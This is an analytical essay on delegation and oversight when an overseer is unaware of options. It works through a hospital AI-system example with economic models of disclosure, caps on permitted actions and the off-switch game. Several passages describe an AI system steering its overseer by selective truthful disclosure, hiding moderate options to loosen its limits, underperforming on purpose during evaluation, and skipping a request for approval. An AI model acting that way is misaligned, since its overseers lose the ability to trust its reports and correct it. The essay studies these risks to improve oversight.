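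An overseer who stops reading a list of two hundred possible faults at the tenth is not informed about the rest. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform a patient by "bombarding" her with technical information or by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. Shah and colleagues raise the same concern about AI. When AI systems volunteer information and ask for approval, they may add to people's mental load and interrupt them more often than they would like. Someone has to shorten the list, and whoever does so gains power over the overseer's verdict by choosing which faults she sees.

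Suppose the system does know about the security hole and the overseer would accept its figures for both risks. Which risks it mentions then determines what she decides.

| What the system mentions | Install | Keep | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk | 4 | 0 | Approve |
| Only wrong records | −2.24 | 0 | Refuse |
| Only the security hole | 4 | −5 | Approve |
| Both | −2.24 | −5 | Approve |

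A system could get her to refuse by mentioning only wrong records, even though everything it told her would be true. She couldn't detect this selection from what she had heard. The system should therefore not do what Mrs Montgomery's doctor did and choose what to mention in order to get a particular verdict.

Courts have struggled with how much of the choice to leave to experts. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a man who died of a cardiac arrest argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs. The cardiologist had not thought them appropriate, because the patient was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of the heart condition they might have treated. The court sided with the cardiologist. It gave the example of a doctor who knows of ten treatments and judges only four reasonable. If a responsible body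 of medical opinion supports that judgment, the doctor need only discuss the four. The court wanted, in part, to avoid overwhelming patients with information.

The commentary *Disappointingly clinical* objects that the ruling is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and could undo much of that case's progress. The objection has some force, because a patient who never hears about the other six treatments cannot question the doctor's reasons for excluding them. But a doctor who had to present treatments she thought unsuitable might only confuse the patient.

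Even if the compromise in *McCulloch* is right for doctors, it would be weaker for AI systems, because it depends on a body of professionals who can disagree. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may produce more correlated outputs than people do. Ten copies of the hospital's system might all agree that a possibility was not worth mentioning, but their agreement would add little to the judgment of one.

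So before the system has a particular update to recommend, the overseer or someone else at the hospital should set the rule for what it mentions. The rule could require a short list of everything that might change the verdict in either direction, with a longer list on request. The system could also log what it left out and why. An auditor could read the log after a bad night and check whether the omissions all favoured the same answer.

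## Delegating to an AI system that knows of more options

An overseer who has to approve every action separately will slow down the hospital's computer service. She could instead give the AI system a list of actions that it may take without asking. Economists call such a list a delegation set, the party who writes it the principal, and the party who acts under it the agent. The principal delegates because the agent will know more about the situation when it arises, and she limits the list because the agent's goals differ slightly from hers.

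Most research on delegation assumes that the principal knows every action the agent could take. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the principal can permit only actions she can name, and the agent decides which others to tell her about.

### Hiding the middle of the range

Their model has four steps:

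1. The agent tells the principal about some actions she did not know of.
2. The principal chooses which of the actions she now knows to permit.
3. The agent learns the state, meaning the facts that determine which action is best, and picks a permitted action.
4. Each party receives a payoff that depends on the state and the action.

The agent communicates before it learns the state, so the principal can't infer anything about the state from what it tells her. Neither pays the other, which suits an AI system that works without wages.

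To apply the model to the hospital, suppose that the severity of faults in the records software and the strength of repairs both range from 0 to 1, and that every severity is equally likely. The system's ideal repair has a strength equal to the severity of the fault. The overseer's ideal repair is always 0.1 weaker, because she cares more about disruption on the wards. This difference of 0.1 is the system's bias. If θ is the severity and y the repair, the system's loss is (y − θ)² and hers is (y − θ + 0.1)². These losses are on a different scale from the one on which a working update is worth 10.

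An overseer who knew every repair would permit all of them up to a cap. For milder faults, the system would choose the repair it prefers, and she would lose 0.1² = 0.01 each time. For more severe faults, it would have to use the cap. She should set the cap at the repair she would want, on average, for those more severe faults. Faults above 0.8 have an average severity of 0.9, and she wants repairs 0.1 weaker than that, so the best cap is 0.8. For a bias of β, the best cap is 1 − 2β.

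Now suppose she knows of no repair close to 0.8. The system does best by telling her about every repair except those within about 0.083 of the cap. For example, it might mention fixing damaged files one at a time, at 0.717, and shutting everything down to reinstall the software, at 0.883. It would not mention rebuilding the database next to the live one, at 0.8.

She would like to stop at 0.8 but cannot name a repair there. Stopping at 0.717 would give the worst faults repairs that are too weak, while adding 0.883 would give them one that is too strong. Because 0.717 and 0.883 are equally far from 0.8, these two errors are equally bad for her, and Auster and Pavoni assume that an indifferent principal chooses what the agent prefers. So she permits everything up to 0.717 plus the single repair at 0.883. The system then uses 0.717 for faults between 0.717 and 0.8, and 0.883 for anything worse.

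| | Overseer's expected loss | System's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| She permits every repair | 0.0100 | 0 |
| She knows every repair and sets the cap at 0.8 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| The system hides the repairs around 0.8 | 0.0095 | 0.0009 |
| She picks one repair in advance for all faults | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |

Her loss rises by only about a tenth when the system doesn't tell her about some repairs, and she still does far better than if she chose a repair without knowing the fault. But the cap was supposed to lower her loss by 0.0013 compared with no limit, and the hidden repairs take away about two thirds of that reduction.

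The system gains from hiding repairs near the cap because it loses little by giving them up. If it hid only those between 0.79 and 0.81, a fault of severity 0.8 would get a repair that was off by 0.01, a loss of 0.0001 for the system. But for a fault of 0.95, it could use 0.81 instead of 0.80, which would cut its loss from 0.0225 to 0.0196. As the gap widens, the lost repairs matter more, and the two effects balance when the gap is 2(√2 − 1)β wide, or about 0.83 times the bias, so the system hides more when the two parties disagree more.

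Her knowledge limits how much the system can hide. If she has heard of a repair at 0.78, the widest useful gap runs from 0.78 to 0.82. If she knows the repair at 0.8, the system can't raise the cap by hiding anything, so it tells her about everything. Knowing one option near 0.8 therefore protects her better than knowing a long list of mild and drastic ones. She might learn of such an option from another hospital before she writes her list.

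### Which limits have this problem

Where actions are amounts, a fair objection to the example is that someone who can think of 0.717 and 0.883 can surely think of 0.8. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies caps on an AI system's highest permitted action, such as a limit on spending or tool use. An overseer can write "up to $800" without knowing what the money could buy, so the system can't create a gap in her list by not mentioning $800.

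Auster and Pavoni point out that a principal who can describe every possible action, but doesn't know which are available, would permit everything below her cap whatever the agent told her. Any action in that range that turned out to be available would already be permitted. The agent could still try to influence where she set the cap by leaving her unsure what was available near it. Gaps in the permitted range arise only when the principal is unaware of some actions, so they are a danger mainly for options that don't form an obvious series, such as methods of repair, suppliers or investment products.

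The model can also be read as one in which the agent makes actions possible instead of revealing them, which may fit AI systems better. The overseer might know that someone could rebuild the database beside the live one, but only the AI system can write the software to do it. If it prepares only the mild repair and the drastic one, she faces the same choice as before, and asking whether there is anything in between will not help unless the AI system also builds that option.

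In other work, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian investors on their dealings with financial advisers. Less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products, and thought those products were more extreme. The model predicts this pattern if advisers hide moderate products from clients who don't know about them. But the data are self-reported, and an adviser might also offer a beginner fewer products to keep the choice simple.

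### Lists of permitted actions and lists of forbidden ones

When the overseer knows every action the system could take, listing what it may do is equivalent to listing what it may not do, since each list determines the other. This fails when she doesn't know about some actions, because those appear on neither list.

| Repair | If she lists permitted repairs | If she lists forbidden repairs |
|---|---|---|
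| On her list | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Known to her but not on her list | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Unknown to her | Forbidden | Allowed |

The choice also affects what the system tells her. If she lists the permitted repairs, the system has a reason to mention a new one, because she might add it. If she lists the forbidden ones, it can already use any repair she hasn't thought of, so mentioning one can only lead her to forbid it. An overseer who writes "do not reinstall everything" may therefore not hear about any other repairs.

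She could try to permit unknown repairs by describing their effects, for example "anything that keeps the records available". Auster and Pavoni warn that whether such a description helps or hurts her depends on details she is unaware of. This example would permit a repair that keeps the records available but mixes them up. A principal who worries about such surprises has a reason to name actions as specifically as she can.

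A list of permitted actions can also fail if the principal is unaware of circumstances rather than actions. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, describe an investor who knows every investment but has thought only about gloomy economic conditions. She lets her adviser make very aggressive investments because she can't imagine conditions in which he would want to. Similarly, an overseer who had never thought of a severe attack on the hospital might leave "disconnect every ward" on the list because she couldn't think of a situation in which it would be used.

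Lei and Zhao find that less aware investors tend to delegate more, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware. If an investor already knows about a range of conditions at least twice as wide as the expert's bias, he tells her about all the others. If she knows about a narrower range, he may tell her about all, some or none of the others. The result depends on investors permitting whatever they think the expert will never use. An overseer can avoid this problem by permitting only the options she can see a use for.

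### Requests for permission after the list is written

A fixed list rules out good repairs that she learns about later, so she could let the system ask for additions once it has seen the fault. Auster and Pavoni call this renegotiation and find that it helps her in some cases and hurts her in others.

Suppose her list has no repairs with strengths between 0.717 and 0.883. A fault of severity 0.73 occurs, and the system asks to use a repair of strength 0.73, which is new to her. She reasons that the system would ask for this repair whenever it preferred it to both 0.717 and 0.883, which would be the case for any severity between about 0.72 and 0.81. She accepts because doing so is slightly better for her on average over this range, since if she refused, the system would use 0.883 for the most severe of these faults.

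An overseer who knew about all the repairs would know that the system would have asked for 0.75 if the severity had been 0.75, and for 0.77 if it had been 0.77. From the request for 0.73, she could infer that the severity was exactly 0.73. She would then want a repair of 0.63 and would refuse the request, because 0.717 is closer to 0.63 than 0.73 is. The unaware overseer can't draw this inference, because she doesn't know about the other repairs the system could have requested. Each request makes her aware of only one more repair, and she compares it only with those already on her list.

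She therefore accepts more requests than a fully aware overseer would, but she can still gain from accepting them. Accepting raises her loss for faults between 0.717 and 0.8, where the system would otherwise have used the weaker 0.717. It reduces her loss for faults between 0.8 and 0.883, where the system would otherwise have used the much stronger 0.883. The second effect is larger, so her expected loss falls from 0.0095 to 0.0092. Auster and Pavoni prove more generally that, for a given level of awareness, a principal like this one gains from allowing requests. They assume that she accepts every new action she would have been willing to add to the original list.

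But a system that expects to ask later has a reason to say less at the start. It can fill any gap below the strongest repair on her list by asking for each missing repair when it needs it. So at the start it only has to get the strongest possible repair onto the list, which it does by making the gap as wide as her knowledge allows. Her loss depends on how far the nearest repair she already knows is from 0.8.

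| Distance from 0.8 to the nearest repair she knows | Her loss with a fixed list | Her loss if the system can ask later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| 0.05 | 0.0090 | 0.0089 |
| 0.10 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 |
| 0.15 | 0.0095 | 0.0098 |
| 0.20 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |

Allowing requests helps her only if she already knows a repair whose strength differs from the ideal cap by no more than about 1.21 times the bias, which here means a strength between 0.679 and 0.921. In the bottom row, the system gets a repair of strength 1 onto the list at the start and can later obtain any weaker repair. Her loss is then 0.01, the same as if she had set no limit.

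Requiring the system to come back to her when something new turns up is therefore less safe than it looks. She would probably do better to find out about the middle of the range first and allow requests afterwards.

### Promising that nothing will get worse

An expert may also keep quiet because the principal would use the new information against him. In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2023) proposes that the principal commit to an initial contract and replace it only if the expert agrees.

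In one of Piermont's examples, an investor can buy one of three assets through a broker. Asset A is worth 4 to the investor if the exchange rate is favourable and 0 if it is not. B is worth 0 and 6 in those cases, and C is worth 2 and 0. The broker gets 0 from A, 2 from B and 4 from C, whatever the exchange rate. The two rates are equally likely, but the investor has never thought of exchange rates and knows only each asset's average value, so he would choose B.

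| Contract | Investor's expected payoff | Broker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B in all cases | 3 | 2 |
| A if the rate is favourable, B if not | 5 | 1 |
| C if the rate is favourable, B if not | 4 | 3 |

The broker won't mention exchange rates, because the investor would then want the contract in the second row, which is worse for the broker. But if the investor has promised to keep B unless the broker agrees to a change, the best contract the investor can get after hearing about exchange rates is the one in the third row. Both are better off with that contract than with B, so the broker mentions exchange rates.

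The promise has a drawback, because the expert can gain by revealing information in stages. If the investor had not known about B either, he would have started with A, which gives the broker nothing. A broker who revealed everything at once would end up with 1, while one who revealed B first and exchange rates later would get 3.

Piermont proves that every scheme that leads the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to one of this kind. So a principal who can't credibly make such a promise can't guarantee full revelation.

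The promise is awkward for an overseer because it would give the AI system a veto over changes to its own permissions. The system may reveal a reason to withdraw a permission, such as that an approved update could mix up the records. Piermont's model excludes that case by assuming that new information never changes the value of a contract the principal already knew about. Where safety is at stake, the overseer should probably keep the right to withdraw permission, even though a system with its own interests may then tell her less.

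### When silence stops being bad news

In many situations an informed party can't gain from silence, because others assume the worst. Suppose the vendor grades each update from 1 to 5 for reliability, and the system can show the overseer the grade or withhold it but can't forge it. A system that wants the update approved will show a 5. Silence then means a 4 or lower, so the system will also show a 4 to keep her from suspecting something lower. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until silence can only mean a 1, a process economists call unravelling.

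Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, show that unravelling can fail when a buyer is unaware of one aspect of quality. In their example, a product has high or low quality in a familiar respect and may also have a feature that the buyer has never thought about. The feature makes a high-quality product more attractive and a low-quality one less attractive, so a seller whose product has the feature mentions it only if the quality is high. If the quality is low, the buyer treats the product as an ordinary one and buys more of it than he would if he knew about the feature.

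The hospital could have the same problem with tests of whether an update matches records to the right patients. An overseer who knows that vendors run such tests will be suspicious if a result is missing, but one who has never heard of the tests won't notice. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models this by assuming that an unaware buyer's beliefs don't change when a seller withholds a rating. Any seller with a below-average rating then prefers to withhold it. Only systems with good results would tell an unaware overseer that the tests exist. Heifetz and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Li and Schipper that somewhat support the prediction that unawareness stops unravelling.

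Li, Peitz and Zhao study a firm that sells to both aware and unaware consumers, and find that it is less likely to disclose information when more of them are unaware. The firm is more likely to disclose if it can target the information precisely, because it can then inform the aware consumers without alerting the rest. This suggests that an AI system should send everything it discloses to everyone who shares responsibility for the decision. But the finding also implies that such a rule could make the system disclose less, which is one reason to make disclosure compulsory. Li and colleagues suggest that a regulator might do so.

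An agent may also reveal some possible costs and stay silent about others. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) considers a buyer who does not know a contractor's costs and has not thought of every level they could take. If she has overlooked only very high costs, a contractor who has them will tell her, since otherwise her offer would not cover them. Contractors with lower costs may tell her too, because they look cheap by comparison, although some of them may lose by it when there are more than three cost levels. If she has overlooked only very low costs, no contractor tells her. By the same logic, an AI system seeking a generous allowance of computing time would tell the overseer that some repairs take longer than she thinks, but not that some are much quicker.

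A hospital can require the system to report the result of every test that anyone has run on an update, and the person who writes this rule doesn't need to know what the tests are. The hospital could also ask several parties. Francetich and Schipper describe a scheme by Pram and Schipper in which a mediator collects the possibilities that each party has raised, shares them with everyone, and lets the parties revise their reports until nobody has anything to add. This works best if the parties are aware of different possibilities, and several copies of one AI system may all be aware of the same ones.

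### Whether these models say anything about AI

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether economists' work on principals and agents could help assess the risks of advanced AI. They were responding to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that this work gives little reason to expect delegation to AI to end in disaster. Carlier and Davidson replied that most of the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. In one widely discussed scenario, disaster happens because people have overlooked an action, so these models rule out that scenario by assumption.

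They were also sceptical about adding unawareness to the models. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, described a system that people reward for reducing carbon dioxide. If people think it can only do this by capturing carbon, and overlook a chemical reaction that would kill everyone, they may reward it for causing that reaction. Anyone can write down such a model, but its conclusion follows directly from the modeller's assumptions. People disagree about how likely they are to overlook an action like this, and the model can't be used to estimate that likelihood.

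Hanson answered that real employers are also unaware of many things. He argued that if their unawareness caused large problems that existing models failed to explain, economists would have had good reason to model it. He added that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

Auster and Pavoni's results support Hanson's view that such models can be informative. They found that an agent would reveal the drastic options and hide the moderate ones, and that permission to ask later could leave the principal worse off. Neither result is obvious in advance. But Carlier and Davidson seem to be right that the models can't estimate the risk of a catastrophe. In the hospital example, the overseer loses at most 0.01 on average because the system's preferences are never more than 0.1 from hers. That 0.1 limit is an assumption, as is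 the system's inability to use a repair she has not permitted. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that research on delegation generally makes the second assumption, because it takes for granted that people can confine an AI system to a list.

Auster and Pavoni assume that the agent has fixed preferences and pursues them strategically, which is the assumption that transfers least well to AI. Their agent always wants a stronger action than the principal does, and works out in advance how she will respond to everything it might reveal. An AI system's preferences, if it has any, may vary with the wording of a request and change when its developers retrain it. The system may leave out the moderate repair because that repair was rare in its training data. In that case, the omissions needn't cluster around the overseer's ideal cap, and switching from a list of forbidden actions to a list of permitted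 ones wouldn't lead the system to reveal more options.

Still, an AI system could behave like the strategic agent without planning to. If its developers reward it whenever an overseer accepts a strong repair, and she accepts strong repairs more often when she hasn't heard of moderate ones, training may teach it to leave the moderate ones out. The developers could also reward it for mentioning moderate repairs, which Auster and Pavoni's principal can't do. So their model is more useful for deciding which omissions to look for than for predicting what a given system will do.

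The overseer may also not know the size or direction of the bias. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system has helpful or harmful goals, and asks how to limit the damage by controlling what the system learns and how much discretion it has. In this model, a harmful system must keep its reports plausible to avoid detection, which restricts what it can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* considers evaluating a system before setting its cap. If bias grows with capability, this works no better than a single cap for all systems, presumably because a capable system could underperform on purpose to get the looser cap.

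### Weighing alignment, accuracy and reach

Before she writes any list, the overseer has to decide whether to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) says that this depends on how closely the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and its reach, meaning which actions and decisions are open to it. In the hospital, the system's values differ by 0.1, it learns how severe each fault is, and it knows repairs that the overseer does not.

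Delegating every possible decision requires more trust than most people could have in an AI system, or in anyone else. Even if the two parties have the same values, the principal must totally trust the agent, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t as well. If their values may differ, she must also come to agree with how the agent ranks any two actions once she learns exactly what it believes and wants.

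Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can find out one amount that is not in the box before deciding. But he also has his own stake in opening it, equally likely to be a bonus of 4 or a loss of 3.

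| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2 |
| Bob, if he wanted only what Alice wants | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own bonus or cost | 1.92 |

Delegating to Bob would gain Alice 0.33 from his better information but lose her 0.42 from his separate interest, so she should decide for herself. If their conflict of interest were slightly smaller, delegating could have been the better choice.

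An agent's access to more options can make delegating worthwhile. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can get only three boxes, which are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. Bob can get those and two more, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If each available box is equally likely to come up, and both open only boxes with an average of at least 0, Alice can expect about 0.67 and Bob 1.9. Alice would therefore gain from delegating to Bob even if he kept 1. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent's extra options can also do harm if they include much worse ones.

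Their method requires Alice to compare the decisions she would face with those Bob would face, and to assign probabilities to both. An overseer who is unaware of some of the system's options can't do this, because she can't list the options that extend its reach. Auster and Pavoni's principal avoids the problem by permitting only the options she can name, but she gives up most of the benefit of the agent's reach unless it tells her about more options.

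Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both parties maximise expected utility, though they accept that this is rarely true of people or of AI systems built from neural networks. They argue that the results are still informative, since delegation can only be harder when the agent is less orderly and less transparent.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who faces the same kind of decision many times could learn whether to delegate by delegating some decisions, making others herself, and comparing the results. In simulations, this approach eventually led to the better choice, and it doesn't require her to know what options the agent has. But she learns about a bad option only after the agent has used it, so they recommend trial and error for low-stakes decisions that recur often. A hospital could use it to decide whether to let its AI system restart printers without asking, but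 not whether to let the system replace the patient records software.

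## When the AI system lacks a possibility that its overseer sees

The AI system accounts for options and faults that the overseer has missed, but not for the paper backup, which she knows about. We ignore wrong records here and assume that the −20 for an outage comes from past outages, when the wards always had their printouts. Tonight she hears that there is a 50% chance the printouts are missing. She values an outage without them at −80.

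| | Works | Outage | Value of installing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.8, worth 10 | 0.2, worth −20 | 4 |
| Overseer | 0.8, worth 10 | 0.1, worth −20, and 0.1, worth −80 | −2 |

Her total credence in an outage is still 0.2, as the ratio rule requires after a refinement. Only the average value of an outage has changed, from −20 to −50, which is enough to make her refuse.

The system has to explain her refusal using the two outcomes on its list. She may have made a mistake, in which case the system might ask again. She may think the chance of an outage is more than one in three. Or she may dislike outages more than the system thought, valuing them below −40.

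Suppose the system settles on a different taste and changes its value for an outage to −50. This reproduces tonight's verdict but leads to wrong recommendations on other nights. Once the printouts are back, installing is worth 4 to her, but the system calculates −2 and doesn't propose it. On a night when the printouts are certainly missing, the system would recommend installing an update with a 0.15 chance of an outage, because it calculates the update's value as 1, while the update is worth −3.5 to her.

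### Finding actions by exploring

Computer scientists have studied how a system might discover what its model lacks. They usually start from a Markov decision process (MDP), which models someone who acts repeatedly using states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) consider a decision-maker who knows only some of the actions but realises that there may be others. She has an extra action, "explore", which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. In chess, exploring means stopping to think.

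Let D(j, t) be the chance that she finds something on attempt t, if j actions remain undiscovered and all her earlier attempts failed. This chance rises with t if she is looking for the power button on a phone, because she rules out more of the surface each time. It falls if she is looking for a proof that may not exist.

Assuming that no attempt is certain to succeed, she can learn to act near-optimally if and only if the sum

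D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

is infinite. Acting near-optimally means getting an average reward as close as she likes to the best available, with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. The algorithm that Halpern and colleagues propose, URMAX, works roughly as follows:

1. Guess the number of states and actions, the highest reward, and how long a good policy takes to pay off.
2. Assume that any action not yet tried often enough earns the highest reward, so that it seems worth trying.
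3. Explore K₀ times in each state, then stop exploring there.
4. Follow the best policy found so far for long enough to keep the average reward high.
5. Raise all the guesses and start again.

K₀ is the smallest number of attempts for which the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the guessed number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With one state and a δ of 0.05, the sum has to reach 4.38.

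| Chance of success on attempt t | Attempts needed (K₀) |
|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | 88 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 121 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | The sum never exceeds 0.65 |

In the last row, the chance of still having found nothing after t attempts is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is always more than one half, so she may never find anything, even if she knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it would earn. In the other two rows she can learn in polynomial time, so the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If the sum grows much more slowly, the time needed can be exponential.

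*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applies the model to a humanoid robot that learns to walk. The robot has a huge number of possible movements, but only a few are useful.

Halpern and colleagues think that unknown states cause less trouble than unknown actions, because a decision-maker notices a new state when an action leads to it. That is reasonable if she can tell that the state is new, but the hospital's system cannot distinguish an outage without printouts from an outage with them. By exploring, it might discover that it could try the update on one ward first, but it would not discover the printouts.

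### Asking about advice that conflicts

The learner in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) can discover this kind of hidden difference with an expert's help. It describes each state by a list of variables, and it cannot observe a variable it is unaware of. In the paper's example, an agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful.

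The expert speaks up only if some time has passed since the last advice, the learner is doing badly enough, and a better action was available. The advice has the form "in the last step, it would have been better to do this than that". The expert doesn't describe the situation in full, because that might take many variables the learner lacks. The learner assumes that the advice applies whenever the situation looks the same to it. At each step:

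1. It takes the action that seems best given its estimates and past advice, or occasionally a random one.
2. It updates its estimates of what actions do and what they earn.
3. If no reward rule using the variables it knows fits all the rewards so far, it asks the expert what else affects the reward.
4. If the expert recommends an action that is new to it, it adds the action to its list.
5. If new advice conflicts with old advice, it asks which variable differed between the two situations.
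6. If it has learned of a new variable, it adds the variable to its model and recalculates.

Suppose that on Monday, with the printouts in place, the overseer tells the system it should have installed an update. On Thursday, with the printouts missing, she says it should have kept the old software. Both nights look the same to the system, so the advice seems contradictory. It asks what was different, and she mentions the printouts.

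Innes and Lascarides's learner then preserves the ratios between its old credences, much as reverse Bayesianism does. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.7 to the theory that outages depend only on the size of an update and 0.3 to the theory that they depend only on how busy the servers are. With the setting used in the experiments, it keeps 90% of its credence on the old theories, which get 0.63 and 0.27. The versions that add the new variable get 0.07 and 0.03. The learner discards its old counts of what happened, since they don't record the new variable.

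The learner also assumes at first that the new variable does not affect how good a state is, and it corrects this through experience. That is fine in a simulation, but a hospital would not want its system to learn how harmful missing printouts are from an actual outage. The system should therefore also ask the overseer how much the new variable matters.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy eventually drops to the level the expert tolerates, if every variable affects the best action in some situation. They tested the learner on two standard problems. In the smaller one, a robot fetches coffee and may get wet. The learner started with one of the four actions and one of the six variables, and it found the best policy. A version that reset its estimates after each discovery took longer. The results were similar on the larger problem, a factory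 with 14 actions, 14 variables and 774,144 combinations of state and action.

When the expert was more tolerant, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because staying dry added little to its reward. The same can happen with an overseer who comments only on poor average performance. If outages are rare, a system that ignores the printouts will do well on average, so the overseer may never mention them.

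The proof also assumes that the expert knows the whole problem and never makes mistakes. But the overseer has never considered that records could be wrong, and she may contradict herself because she is tired. The learner would then ask which variable explains the contradiction, even though no variable does. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

### What a choice reveals when the lists of options differ

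Many systems infer people's preferences from their choices instead of from advice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when the system is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. If a robot assumes the shopper considered both packs, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

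The robot models the person as choosing better options more often, but not always. If C is the set of options and r(c) is the value of option c to someone with preferences θ, the probability of choosing c is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to work out which preferences best explain the choice.

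Suppose the overseer knows two ways to install an update, one with 2 hours of downtime and one with 5. She dislikes downtime, so she picks the 2-hour method. The system doesn't know about the 5-hour method, but it knows two others she has never heard of, one with no downtime and one with 1 hour. The system starts out thinking she is equally likely to lose or gain 1 unit of value per hour of downtime, and β is 1.

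| Options the system thinks she considered | Its credence that she dislikes downtime |
|---|---|
| 2 or 5 hours (her actual options) | 0.95 |
| 0, 1 or 2 hours | 0.12 |
| 0, 1, 2 or 5 hours | 0.66 |

Using its own list, the system concludes almost the opposite of the truth, because she seems to have picked the option with the longest downtime. A sensible designer would rule out the possibility that a hospital prefers downtime, but the system could make the same mistake about a less obvious preference, such as how much she cares about cost. Adding the 5-hour method to the system's list corrects the direction of the inference, even though the list still contains two options she didn't consider.

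Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a robot crossing a grid that contained lava. They measured regret, the reward lost by having the wrong list. When the best option was only on the robot's list, average regret was 2.06 if the robot's list lacked some of the person's options and 0.23 if it contained all of them. When both lists contained the best option, average regret was close to zero. They therefore suggest erring towards a long list of options that the person might have considered.

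If the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can easily detect that the list is wrong and should fall back on a safe policy. The overseer's refusal doesn't show that the system's list is wrong, because "keep the old system" is on both lists. If she said "install it after you have reprinted the records", the system would immediately detect that it had missed something.

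A system can also check whether its list of possibilities explains a correction well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates how much a robot should trust what it learns from a person's input. The robot learns less from the input if none of the preferences it can represent explains that input well. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and Tomlin (2020) also have the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the robot from situations where the feature is strongly present to ones where it is absent.

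But a poor fit is ambiguous, since the person may have made a mistake. A good fit can also mislead. The hospital's system can fully explain a single refusal by lowering its value for outages. It would need data on refusals and approvals from several nights, with and without printouts, before that explanation no longer fit.

### The off-switch argument

A well-known argument suggests that a system can accept a refusal without understanding it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure of U.

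A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with the robot's better alternative, waiting therefore gains

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

But people make mistakes, and some, such as a toddler in a driverless car, shouldn't be given an off switch. The next table assumes that the overseer refuses 5% of the updates she should approve, that she otherwise decides correctly, and that asking her has no downside in itself.

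| What the system thinks possible | Install without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| An outage is worth −20 to her (0.9) or −60 (0.1) | 3.2 | 3.42 |
| An outage is worth −20 to her (0.9) or −30 (0.1) | 3.8 | 3.61 |
| An outage is worth −20, but there is a 1/4 chance that she knows the printouts are missing | 1 | 2.85 |

In the second row, the system is uncertain about her values, but installing is worthwhile whichever value is right. It can foresee her refusing only by mistake, so it estimates that it does better by not asking. Its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer because that uncertainty doesn't cover the real reason for refusing. Once the printouts are on its list, asking is clearly better.

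A defender of the argument can reply that the system needs only a credence that U is negative, not to know why. Suppose it keeps a catch-all credence that the overseer knows a reason it has missed, and thinks such a reason would make installing worth −8. In the second row, a credence of just over 0.023 is enough to make asking worthwhile. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a similar catch-all credence for an agent that suspects its causal models are incomplete.

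This is the best reply, and such a reserve has little downside. But someone has to choose its size, and the system must also believe that the overseer's refusals are evidence of reasons the system has missed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows how it could fail to believe this. In that game, the human and the AI system each see only part of the situation, and the system has no incentive to defer if it observes everything the human observes. The hospital's system might wrongly believe that it does, because its model has no way to represent the overseer's knowledge of the printouts.

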